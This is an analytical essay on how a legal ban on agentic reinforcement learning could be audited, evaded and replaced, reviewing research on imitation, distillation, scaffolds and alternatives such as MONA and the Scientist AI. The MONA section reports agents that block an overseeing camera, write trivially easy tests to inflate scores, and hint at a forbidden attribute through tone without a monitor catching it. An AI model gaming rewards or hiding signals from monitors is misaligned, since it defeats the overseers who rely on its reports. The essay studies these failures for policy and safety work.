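The Great American AI Act, a US draft from June 2026, includes licensed auditors. The government could revoke the license of an auditor who was careless, leaked a client's secrets or became too friendly with the client. A license alone would not give the auditor access to everything. Scher's list includes a stronger arrangement, full-time auditors inside the company, modelled on the inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Auditors with deep access can establish facts that people without it cannot. For example, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports that two outside reviewers found OpenAI's RL runs were unmonitored when their testing began.

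Companies would resist opening the same files to a regulator even if they had no violations to hide. Reward code and task environments help distinguish one company's agents from another's, and anyone who copies the weights has the whole product. Donaghy and colleagues can invite the public to check their model step by step because they have published everything. Choi and colleagues assume that the auditor sees the weights and data and keeps them safe, and Xia and colleagues also give the auditor the states and data needed for each check.

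Shavit suggests doing the reruns on a cluster that both sides trust. The developer would load its files there, the inspector's software would check them, and only the verdict would leave the cluster. That protects the weights from the inspector but doesn't fully solve the problem of reading reward code. A program can verify that an update follows from a given reward function, but deciding whether the reward depends on something forbidden may take a person, at least in disputed cases, and that person will learn how the company trains its agents. The obvious safeguard would be to license that person, with heavy penalties for disclosure, similar to how accountants are licensed.

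Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope to avoid disclosure with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. The developer would commit to a secret description of its training before starting. An auditor would then challenge randomly chosen steps and receive a proof of about 200 kilobytes that those steps followed the description. The same system could prove that the run contained no RL phase, which would be enough for a law against RL in general but not for one that allows RL on mathematics and forbids run D. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the system would add between 2% and 10% to the cost of training and that a working version could be ready in about three years. The current design covers only pretraining and excludes models that use only some of their weights for each token, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. It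 also depends on proving the step in which training calculates how to change each weight. Nobody has yet done this for a complete language model, even one with a million weights, in the arithmetic that chips actually use.

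## How could developers obey the wording and still get agents?

A ban on one training method does little if developers can get the same kind of agent by another. Two draft clauses from earlier sections leave room for this. The length clause forbids updating a model on the results of episodes with more than 30 outside responses. The signal clause forbids training signals that depend on what happens after anyone uses a model's output. A developer could try to get around them, without hiding anything from an inspector, by using recorded sessions, existing agents, short tasks, scaffolds or divided projects.

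### Imitating recorded sessions

An agent's session is a text of commands and the computer's output, so a language model can learn to continue it like any other text. At each point, the model learns to predict the next command from everything that has happened so far. In doing so, it also learns what a competent agent does after a test fails.

*SWE-Lego* (January 2026) reports that a 32-billion-weight model trained by imitation alone, on 18,000 validated sessions, solved 52.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each task comes from a real fault report on a Python project, and the agent must make the failing tests pass without breaking the others (*SERA*, 2026). *Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes a similar result from only 5,016 sessions, recorded from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The student scored 48.6% without any multi-turn agentic RL, against 62.3% for its teacher, though earlier training on software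 tasks in a fixed sequence of steps contributed to the student's score.

The length of the recordings matters, up to a point. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) took 59,407 sessions in which DeepSeek-V3.2 worked by typing commands. They trained four copies of an 8-billion-weight model on these sessions, cutting them off at a different length for each copy. Each copy then attempted every task in the Terminal-Bench benchmark eight times.

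| Tokens imitated per session, at most | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved at least six times in eight | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 78 | 24 | 4 | 10 hours |
| 8,192 | 97 | 25 | 8 | 22 hours |
| 12,288 | 111 | 29 | 9 | 35 hours |
| 16,384 | 110 | 26 | 9 | 51 hours |

The model trained only on the openings of sessions tended to stop too early. Models trained on longer recordings learned to recover from errors, but the one trained on the longest also learned to keep going unnecessarily. Its successful attempts took 12.7 rounds on average, against 10.8 for the 12,288-token model. Dang and colleagues suggest that sessions diverge more the longer they run, so a model learns less about the later stages from a fixed number of recordings. They did better by starting from the 8,192-token model and adding only the long sessions to which it assigned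 the highest probability. With three quarters of those sessions, successful attempts rose to 126.

All this took four Nvidia H100 chips. At the rate assumed earlier for that chip, even the 51-hour run used only about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a thirtieth of the level at which monitoring of training would start under the MIRI draft treaty.

The length clause allows imitation, as would any approved-methods list that included it. The signal clause forbids developers to select AI sessions because they succeeded, and there is some reason to think this would make imitation less effective. In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on a crafting game in which the player combines materials into new items. When inefficient or mistaken ways of playing outnumbered good ones by two to one in the training data, success on longer tasks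 fell almost to zero because early mistakes compounded.

But a good teacher model rarely fails, so there is little to filter out. If the developers of OriGent, the hardware-engineering agent, made one attempt per task, keeping the failures would have changed less than 3% of their data. The probability filter that Dang and colleagues used would also remain legal, since it depends only on the probabilities the student model already assigns.

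A stricter clause could forbid training a general-purpose model to reproduce any session, successful or not, in which an AI system received more than 30 outside responses. Developers would then have to remove agent logs from the web pages they use for pretraining, and could not train a support chatbot on its own longer conversations. Extending the clause to recordings of people would also cover help-desk transcripts and long forum threads about broken software, which are ordinary pretraining text.

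Safety is another reason to treat copying people differently from copying agents. Cohen's case for trusting imitation is about copying people. A student that copies an RL-trained agent copies something that learned to pursue reward, and may pick up its tricks for getting it. *SWE-Lego* notes that solutions leaked through a project's version history have often inflated earlier agents' scores.

### Distilling an existing agent

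Recorded sessions show the student only the situations its teacher got into. On-policy distillation, the method DeepSeek uses to merge its specialists, avoids this because the student makes its own attempts. Training reduces

L = E[ Σₖ Σₜ KL( pₖₜ ‖ qₖₜ ) ],

where pₖₜ is the student's probability distribution for token t of turn k, qₖₜ is the teacher's, and KL is the divergence described earlier. If the student gives a command a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 5%, the update makes the command less likely, whether or not the project later succeeds.

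Men and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary RL in their crafting game. Distillation helped in a wider range of conditions, especially when the earlier training data was poor or the tasks were long, because the teacher corrects each step instead of giving a single reward at the end. But this advantage depends on having an ideal teacher. When the teacher's recipes differed from the student's, distillation could damage what the student had already learned without fully replacing it.

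Under the length clause, a developer could argue that the update does not depend on "the result of an episode", since success and failure lead to the same calculation. The signal clause is harder to apply because the student's commands run and their output shapes the text that the teacher grades next, so a court might find a forbidden signal. The developer could avoid the question by having the teacher grade recorded sessions.

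The law could close the gap more firmly by treating a model trained on another model's outputs or probabilities as if it had received that model's training. Taken literally, this rule would make almost every new model illegal, because so much text on the web now comes from AI. It would also ban a mathematics model that had learned from an agent's written proofs. Limiting the rule to outputs from tasks with outside responses would allow the mathematics model and still cover DeepSeek's merging of its agent specialists.

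### Agents that already exist

Both imitation and distillation need a teacher, and many are available. *SWE-Next* (2026) recorded 3,700 selected sessions from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini, then trained on them with eight chips. Anyone with access to those products could have done much the same. The sessions used to train Kimi-Dev were already public.

Some agents are public too. Zhang and colleagues describe how Alibaba trained Qwen3-Coder by RL on long, multi-turn tasks in 20,000 parallel environments, and anyone can download its weights. *KLong* (2026) presents an open-source agent built for tasks too long to fit in a model's context. Under a ban on future training, people could still run these models, train them further by permitted methods, or use their outputs to train other models.

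To change that, a legislature would have to regulate the models as well as the training. It could let people keep running agents trained before a certain date but forbid developers to use them as teachers or starting points. Companies that now adapt an open-weight coding agent to their own software would have to stop, though officials would be unlikely to find every downloaded copy. The best available teacher would stop improving if every country observed the date, but a single country that didn't could supply recordings from its newer agents to everyone else.

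A ban in the United States alone would not stop Chinese companies, which already train agents by RL. American chip controls may slow them but do not prevent all such work. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes an RL run on 128 Huawei chips, and the developers then published the weights. This is weak evidence about frontier agents, because 128 chips is a small cluster and the model judges coding agents' sessions rather than carrying out the tasks itself.

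An American company could also have a foreign affiliate do the training. A statute could cover affiliates and bar the sale of models trained abroad by the forbidden method, much as product rules apply to imports. Sellers would then need a training history for every foreign model, including harmless ones whose developers have no reason to share their records.

### Training on short tasks

Long episodes cause trouble for developers as well as regulators. According to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), the same action can lead to very different final scores, and this variation can grow exponentially with episode length, which makes RL unstable. Many developers would train on short tasks if the skill carried over to long ones.

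Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, tested whether task length alone makes training difficult. They built tasks with identical rules and reasoning that differed only in how many actions a solution took. Longer tasks made training severely unstable, because the agent seldom found a solution and could not identify which of its actions had helped. They report two remedies that worked on web navigation, Sudoku and the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour: larger actions that bundle several steps, and subgoals. Agents trained on the shortened tasks could often handle longer ones without more training. The main model was small, with 1.7 billion weights, according to labindex's *horizon length*, a summary of the research.

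Both remedies would help a developer stay within the length clause. A puzzle that takes 120 moves needs only 24 responses if the agent makes five moves per response.

In other experiments, models trained on short tasks mostly failed at longer ones. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a model trained on tasks of four tool calls completed 19 of 20 such tasks but only 4 of 20 that needed sixteen calls. If each call had failed independently at the rate implied by the short tasks, it would have completed about 16 of the longer ones. The test used one small model, which saw only the most recent part of its history. Men and colleagues found a sharper drop with a model trained only on crafting tasks of one to five steps. It solved 93% of new tasks of that length within eight tries, but 0.8% of tasks with six to eight steps and none that were longer. Adding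 5% of the available middle-length sessions to the training raised success on the six-to-eight-step tasks to 52%.

The results may differ because the fortieth empty cell of a Sudoku takes the same reasoning as the fourth, while a longer task in the crafting game requires the model to connect recipes that it has only used separately. Software work is probably more like crafting. Run D (long software work with tools) has 300 actions, ten times the legal limit, and none of these experiments tested a tenfold jump in length.

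A developer can also lengthen the reasoning without adding responses. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) chained school mathematics problems so that each answer supplied a number for the next problem. The model received the whole chain in one prompt and was rewarded only for the final answer. Training began with single problems and worked up to chains of five. Accuracy rose from 6.7% to 18.8% on chains of four, and from 3.6% to 9.8% on chains of five. RL on single problems alone did not improve accuracy on the longer chains, but training on chains of up to three raised accuracy on chains of four to 15.6%.

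This is run C (mathematics without tools) in another form, and both draft clauses allow it at any length. The gains extended to competition mathematics and to tests with long inputs, but Motwani and colleagues did not test for gains in work with tools. *R-Horizon* (2025) describes the same kind of chaining for larger reasoning models.

There is some evidence that training on another kind of short task improves tool use. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that "agentless" RL, in which the model repairs software without acting as a free-running agent, also made it better at repairing software as an agent. The length clause would allow this training if each repair were a single reply, but the signal clause would forbid it if the reward came from running the repaired program. Nvidia's developers still went on to agentic RL with up to 200 turns, which suggests they did not consider the short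 version a full substitute.

*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) raises the possibility that a ban on RL targets the wrong stage of training. Ma and Anand taught a model with 8 billion weights to write small programs by combining functions. After imitating 250 two-function examples, it solved about a third of new two-function tasks within 64 tries, but only 2.2% of three-function tasks. RL made it somewhat more likely to find solutions it could already reach, but did not detectably improve its results on tasks that combined more functions. The model needed separate examples for each number of functions. This conflicts with the claim by Motwani and colleagues that RL taught their model new ways of reasoning. Ma and Anand's tasks involved no tools and mostly no written reasoning, so the disagreement remains open. If their findings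 also apply to agents, recordings of long tasks matter more for training than rewards for completing them.

No description of the training can fully close this gap, because the long-horizon ability appears only when someone tests the finished model. Lowering the limit on responses would narrow the gap but also forbid more training that is harmless.

### Putting a scaffold around a permitted model

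Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their safety guarantees "do not preclude" using the predictor as part of an agentic system, and they plan for that use. In their design, any agency the system needs comes from ordinary code that people can inspect, and the predictor screens each proposed action for harm. They place the safety of agentic scaffolds outside the scope of the paper.

Converting a predictor into an agent takes very little code. For example, a program could list 20 possible commands and query the predictor for how likely a piece of software is to pass its tests if someone runs each command next. The program runs the command with the highest probability, adds the computer's reply to the record and starts again. After 300 rounds and 6,000 queries, it has done the work of an agent. The loop, rather than the predictor, selects for passing the tests. A customer who wanted fewer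 refusals could leave out the screening step, and Requirement 3.36 would not prevent that because it covers only training.

How well this works depends on the predictor and on how easily the task divides. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes an extreme success with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs. The scaffold gave each small step to several model calls, took a vote and discarded suspicious answers. It completed more than a million steps without a mistake.

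Voting explains most of this. A model that errs on 1% of steps will usually fail within a few hundred. If nine independent copies vote, the majority is wrong with a probability of about

126 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁸,

so a million steps would go through without an error almost 99% of the time. But real copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, and somebody has to know how to divide the task. The Towers of Hanoi has a known solution that breaks it into single moves. A software project doesn't.

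*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-horizon agents, finds that agents increasingly rely more on the scaffold than on the model's own reliability to keep a long task on course, though it adds that the two are hard to separate. Developers can also improve the scaffold by trying a hundred sets of instructions, keeping the one with which the agent finishes the most projects, and storing notes from earlier attempts for later ones. This is selection by consequences, but both draft clauses allow it because the weights never change.

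The signal clause could cover instructions, stored notes and surrounding software as well as weights. That would outlaw ordinary product testing, in which a company keeps the version that works best for its customers. A limit on use would interfere less with development, but requiring a person's approval after every 30 actions would repeatedly interrupt lawful work.

### Dividing one long task into many

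A developer could also train on the pieces of a long project separately. *HiMAC* (2026) gives a formal version. One part of the system writes a plan, which is a list of subgoals, and another carries them out:

P(actions, plan | task) = P(plan | task) × Πₜ P(aₜ | observations so far, current subgoal).

The developers optimise the two parts separately, because the chance of getting a long sequence right in one go shrinks exponentially with its length.

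A developer could split Run D's 300 actions into 12 subgoals of 25 actions, each with its own reward. To prevent this, the length clause joins episodes when one starts from files or memory that an earlier one left behind. But the developer could start the later pieces from files that a contractor had prepared, or from the middle of another agent's recorded session. Under the clause's wording, the 12 pieces would then be unrelated exercises. KLong's developers already split long recordings into pieces for imitation, though they did so because the sessions were too long to train on whole.

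*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) offers a definition that would be harder to get around. It calls a task long-horizon when the outcome materially depends on keeping track of state, maintaining dependencies or recovering from problems across repeated interactions. In its running example, an agent takes 98 actions over 22 minutes, but only two have external effects, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. A clause based on this definition could treat all exercises drawn from one project as a single task, whoever prepared the files. It would also treat a language course as a single task if each lesson builds on the last. The word "materially" would leave developers unsure whether the clause covered their training unless they could ask a regulator first.

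Dividing a task also changes what the training rewards. If each piece is rewarded within 25 actions, nothing pushes the model to sacrifice the current piece for a later one. This is much of what the ban's supporters want, even if the assembled system can work for days. The planner is an exception, because a developer who scores a plan by whether the whole project succeeds is rewarding a single reply for consequences 300 actions away. The signal clause covers this whether the score comes from another program carrying out the plan or from a second model's estimate of success. The length clause covers only the first case, because it counts responses to any program acting for the model, and in the second case nobody carries out the plan.

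### Which route weakens the ban most?

Imitating existing agents is the most serious way around a ban that covers only the training method. Models trained this way have reached much of their teachers' ability on real software tasks, the computing costs little, and many recordings of agents at work are already public. The length clause permits this training, and the signal clause only stops the developer from discarding failed attempts, which a strong teacher seldom produces. There is much weaker evidence that short-task training works for software tasks, and scaffolds depend heavily on the quality of the permitted model.

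Imitation requires a teacher that someone has already trained. A worldwide ban that also covered the use of agents as teachers could hold students near the level of the last legal agent. A national ban limited to RL would let domestic developers copy each new foreign agent soon after its release. To prevent that, the law would have to cover the source of a model's training data as well as the training method.

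## How capable would the permitted systems be?

If a law also closed those routes, so that developers could neither train agents on long tasks nor copy existing ones, they could still build predictors without goals, agents that earn reward one step at a time, and models that reason at length without tools. Some supporters of restrictions argue that such systems would provide most of what people want from AI. This is plausible for answering questions and proving theorems, but doubtful for software and other computer work, where training on whole tasks seems mainly to teach a model to recover from its mistakes.

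### The Scientist AI

Bengio and his collaborators wrote their rule on training signals for a design called the Scientist AI, which Bengio founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero to build. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor returns 0.05. If a user wants a report or a computer program, software around the Predictor has to assemble it, for instance by using the Predictor to find which of several drafts is most likely to be correct.

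Bengio and colleagues divide the system into three stages. The first prepares the data, using software to sort raw text into facts and claims. Measurements, proved theorems and the output of executed programs count as facts. Almost everything else is recorded as something a certain source said on a certain date. A 1950s advertisement calling cigarettes healthy would become a fact about what a tobacco company printed, and the Predictor would have to infer whether cigarettes are healthy.

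The second stage trains the Predictor to answer such questions as a Bayesian would, by starting from prior probabilities and updating them on the evidence. Suppose a new treatment has a 30% chance of working. A newspaper would report that it works with a probability of 60% if it does and 20% if it doesn't. Once the report appears, the probability that the treatment works is

0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 56%.

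If ten websites then copy the newspaper, the figure should hardly change, because they would have copied it whether or not the claim was true. An ordinary language model trained on all eleven versions would instead become more likely to repeat the claim.

Nobody can do this calculation exactly for every statement in ordinary language, so a neural network learns to approximate it. The network can answer immediately, or it can first evaluate intermediate statements proposed by a second component, the Explainer. For a mathematical conjecture, these might be the steps of a proof sketch. Whenever the data shows that someone said X, the Explainer must also propose "X is true" as a possible reason why they said it. Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn this way about truths that the data never lists as facts.

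This is probably the weakest part of the case for the design's accuracy, because outside mathematics and science the data would consist almost entirely of claims. Bengio and colleagues assume that the truth tends to be the simplest explanation of what many sources say, though they acknowledge that this still has to be tested experimentally. The assumption seems safe for claims about a mountain's height, but much less so for claims about a politician's motives.

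In the third stage, software decides whether to release the answer. LawZero's example is a user who asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. The software then asks it how likely serious harm is if the user sees that figure, and how likely it is if the user gets no answer. LawZero supposes that the first probability is 30%. If the second were 1%, answering would multiply the odds of harm by

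(0.30 / 0.70) ÷ (0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 42,

so the software would withhold the answer. The designers choose the threshold, and a strict one would also turn away toxicologists.

Much of this has not been built. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the data stage but give no finished algorithm for sorting the text. They leave an efficient approximation of the Bayesian calculation to future work, and their arguments for accuracy hold only with enough data and computing. LawZero's research page describes theory and an experiment on whether existing open-weight models detect disturbances to their internal activity, but it gives no benchmark scores for the Scientist AI. Without scores, there is no way to tell how much more or less capable the design is than an ordinary language model of the same size.

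According to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. That is a small budget for this industry. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the RL stage of Reflection AI's Beam model alone would cost about $14 million. LawZero's first product will be a guardrail that estimates whether an action by another AI, such as Claude or Gemini, could cause harm, and blocks it if the risk is too high. Because such a guardrail is useful only while people keep building agents, even a very good one would be weak evidence that the Predictor could replace them.

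### Rewarding one step at a time

Another design keeps reinforcement learning but stops rewarding the agent for preparing something that pays off later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind with Rohin Shah as senior author, call the method myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary RL, training favours the action *a* in situation *s* that maximises

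r(s, a) + E[ later rewards ],

where r is the immediate reward. In MONA it favours the action that maximises

r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

Training then rewards only as much planning as the overseer puts into the approval. The agent can still work on a 300-step task, since the overseer can approve a step that becomes useful much later. But if the agent found a way to take over its scoring program, it would get no reward for the preparatory steps unless they looked helpful to the overseer in their own right.

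Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. Each box earns 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. If the honest solution takes 10 steps, it scores 0.90. An agent that first blocks the camera's view can push in two boxes, and if that takes 25 steps, it scores 1.75. An agent trained with ordinary RL learned to block the camera, but one trained with MONA did not, because blocking the camera earns no immediate points and the overseer sees no use in it. When the MONA agent was allowed to plan further ahead, it was more likely to cheat but also tended to perform better. With a very unreliable overseer, it needed to do some planning of its own to complete the task at all.

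The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on two-step tasks. In the first experiment, the model wrote tests for a program, earned a reward if the tests were valid, and then wrote a program to pass them. Ordinary RL taught it to write valid but very easy tests, so its measured score rose while its programs did badly on proper tests. The MONA version had a lower measured score but wrote better programs.

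In the second, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. With ordinary RL, the model learned to hint at nationality through tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

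The protection depends on not basing approval on results. In a variation on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a second, unchanging model finish each decision and based approval of the summary on that model's success. Under this form of approval, the summaries again contained hints about nationality.

MONA also cannot prevent cheating that fits into a single step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers instead of computing them. It gives up good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn. They still expect MONA could exceed human performance, partly because judging a plan is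 easier than coming up with one. They do not recommend it for current systems, for which they prefer better monitoring.

A good overseer may be hard to build. In the original grid-world data, agents trained with ordinary RL cheated 91.5% of the time, while agents trained with MONA and a perfect overseer never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect overseer with a trained classifier. In the best version, agents still never cheated, but they did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. These were pilot runs of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the agents may just have needed more training.

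A developer could argue that the draft length clause permits MONA, because each update depends on the approval of one action and not on "the result of an episode". The draft signal clause would forbid MONA, because it bans any signal based on what a person predicts will happen after someone uses an output, and the overseer's approval is such a prediction. Requirement 3.36 excludes MONA for the same reason. A legislature that adopted Bengio's rule would therefore ban one of the main alternatives to agentic RL unless it wrote an exemption. The exemption would have to require that the overseer's approval not depend on observed results.

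### Reasoning models and Tool AI

Both clauses allow RL on reasoning without tools (run C). It needs no new design, and the abilities it produces are well established. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, by writing proofs in ordinary language without tools. Later results are harder to interpret. For example, OpenAI's long-running model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, but that does not show what a model without agentic training could do.

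Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes a much broader category called Tool AI. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his online essay *Keep The Future Human*, sorts AI by autonomy, generality and intelligence. An auction bot is autonomous but narrow and not very intelligent. AlphaGo plays Go brilliantly but does nothing else. Aguirre would accept systems like these with little hesitation, allow systems with two of the properties under careful management, and rule out systems that fully combine all three.

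This limit applies to finished systems, so its effects differ from those of a ban on a training method. It would let a company train a warehouse robot on episodes of any length. It would also allow general systems up to human level, which might include some current coding agents. But it could rule out an agent built by putting a scaffold around a legally trained model.

Aguirre thinks that by giving up the combination "we may lose surprisingly little". AI could make existing physicists and doctors more productive without replacing them. DeepMind's AlphaFold supports this view, since it transformed the prediction of protein structures without agentic training. Aguirre admits that some cures would arrive later, which he considers a real loss. He argues that humanity could still build the more powerful systems once it knew how to make them safe, whereas a disaster might be irreversible. This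 is a reason to accept the loss whatever its size, which he does not try to estimate.

### Does RL add ability or draw it out?

A ban would make models only slightly less capable if pretraining already gave them most of their ability and RL merely made them use it more reliably. Users of a permitted model could then make up for the missing training by having the model attempt a task more times. Researchers have debated whether RL's role is this limited since 2025, mostly using mathematics problems.

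They usually measure *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a pretrained model solves a problem 2% of the time, and RL raises this to 40%. The trained model is then twenty times as likely to succeed on a single attempt. But the pretrained model has a 99.4% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts, and the trained model needs 10 attempts to reach the same chance. In this case, RL saves 246 attempts on a problem the pretrained model could already solve.

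Many experiments are consistent with this. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites findings that pretrained models catch up with RL-trained ones when given enough attempts, and that they can already check their work and abandon failed approaches. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), RL can even lose solutions that the original model would occasionally have found. Standard RL has trouble going beyond the original model's abilities because a model learns nothing when all its attempts fail, as they do on the problems that most require a new idea. The paper argues that a curriculum, which introduces problems in a planned order, can overcome this.

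*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues, by contrast, that RL creates new abilities by improving the simpler skills that a long solution combines. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will succeed about once in a thousand attempts. If RL raises each step to 90%, the model will succeed 35% of the time, although none of the steps is new. Whether that counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, but for a user limited to five attempts, the original model effectively could not solve the problem.

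Most of this evidence concerns run C, which would stay legal under the ban. It is relevant to the ban only if results are similar for long tasks that use tools, and two studies from 2026 suggest that they are not entirely similar.

### The same model with and without agentic training

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of a model with 7 billion weights. One had no extra training, one was trained to imitate 200 worked examples, and one was trained by RL on the same 200 problems. The problems required searching a small collection of texts. In the harder kind, the second search depended on the first, as when a question asks for the nationality of a film's director without naming the director. Each version had 64 attempts at every test problem, with up to five rounds of interaction per attempt on the search problems.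 The table gives the number of problems, out of 100, that each version solved at least once.

| Task | No extra training | Imitation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics without tools | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, the RL-trained and untrained models were essentially tied on single attempts, but the gap between them grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of the usual result in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL with tools expands what an agent can do, but the evidence is thin. The RL-trained model solved five problems that the untrained model never solved, and failed one that the untrained model solved. If the training made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time.

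The comparison with imitation is firmer. The RL-trained model solved nine dependent-search problems that the imitation-trained model missed, and missed one that the other solved. A split this uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. But Zhai and colleagues built the examples for imitation from a dataset's annotations instead of recording a good agent at work. Models that imitated real agents did much better in the software experiments described earlier.

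Episodes of five rounds would also be legal under the length clause, so this study is more informative about how much capability the signal clause would remove. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at what changes when tasks run for many turns, using four kinds of task, including programming, database queries and a simple game of crossing a frozen lake. The RL-trained models solved more problems than the original models however many attempts both had. With fewer turns allowed per attempt, the advantage shrank, and on some tasks the original model did better.

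They then put both versions of a model with 4 billion weights into identical situations and compared their next moves. The RL version made the better move in 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of game situations, so its individual moves were, if anything, slightly worse. But when the researchers first inserted a mistake, the RL version made the better move in about two thirds of cases. Starting from the same mistake, it finished 38.5% of the programming tasks, against 22.9% for the original, and 51.3% of the games, against 38.6%.

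Another measurement helps explain how a model can improve at whole tasks without choosing better steps. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the original model assigned the trained model's individual actions only slightly lower probability than its own. But small differences multiply over a long session. By the end of a successful session, the trained model assigned the full text a probability roughly 10⁹⁹ times higher than the original model did (a log-probability difference of about 228). This ratio exaggerates the difference in ability, because the original model could do the same work with different wording. Still, it suggests that extra attempts will not always make up for missing agentic training, even when the original model can produce every individual step.

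The ban should therefore reduce capability mainly on long unattended work. Someone who consults a model in a few short exchanges and catches its errors would lose little of what agentic RL adds. Dang and colleagues found that models can also learn to recover from errors by imitating long recordings, so the size of the loss depends heavily on whether the law allows that kind of training.

### Which kinds of work would suffer?

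*Feynman-0 Flash*, a December 2026 report by the developer BenchFlow, gives a rough comparison between kinds of work. It describes agentic RL on physics research tasks, starting from GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model with 320 billion parameters.

| Test | GLM-5.3-Flash | After agentic RL |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierPhysics: whole research projects | 1.5% | 7.1% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science: scientific tasks on a computer | 4.8% | 10.0% |
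| Terminal-Bench 4.0: command-line tasks | 35.8% | 37.9% |
| SciCode: programming for scientific problems | 51.6% | 56.1% |
| GPQA Diamond: multiple-choice science questions | 89.5% | 89.8% |

The research scores roughly doubled or more, while the score on written questions barely changed. The comparison is imperfect because only the GPQA figures come from runs in the same setup. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the original model had 8 hours per task and the trained one had 24, which may account for some of the gain. The 7.1% score represents only 4 of 56 projects. GLM-5.3-Flash had apparently already been through post-training, so the table shows the effect of additional agentic RL rather than the full difference between a model with agentic RL and one without it.

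Other scores in BenchFlow's comparison suggest that a model can answer science questions very well and still be unable to carry out a physics project. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.3% on GPQA Diamond, close to the best score there, but 0% on FrontierPhysics, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 33.3%.

Question answering and forecasting are therefore the easiest work to keep. A developer can legally train a forecaster on past events, whose outcomes are fixed. The forecaster still has to find relevant news, but ordinary software can run a handful of searches for it. The untrained model in the search experiment also managed most of the dependent searches when given enough attempts. If the Scientist AI works, it would perform best on these tasks.

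Permitted models should also remain good at mathematical proof. A failed attempt wastes only computation, and an approved checker can identify a correct proof, so a model can make thousands of attempts and keep whichever succeeds. Both draft clauses also allow the model to learn from the checker's results.

Software has some of the same advantages, because tests can check a program and a sandbox can be reset. A company could run a permitted model 64 times and keep a program that passes, but it would have to pay for all 64 attempts and would need tests that faulty programs rarely pass. Repeated sampling becomes impractical when each attempt takes hours, or when success depends on hundreds of steps going right in sequence.

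A ban would probably hurt most on work in other people's accounts and systems. On AppWorld, the simulated set of everyday apps, a small model could do almost nothing before agentic RL. Making 64 attempts and keeping the best one isn't an option when each attempt sends a real payment. But Zhu and colleagues warn, based on their results, that if agentic RL teaches models to recover from mistakes without making fewer of them, it is poor preparation for actions that nobody can undo, such as bank transfers or deleting a database. For those actions, a slower system that asks a person first might be the better product even without a ban.

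Laboratory work, too, only partly requires agency. A system can predict which molecule will bind to a protein, or suggest an experiment, without it. Running a laboratory for a week does require agency, because the system has to respond when equipment fails or samples spoil. Human technicians could keep running the laboratory, but that would give up the speed expected of an automated one.

### Would tools lose to agents?

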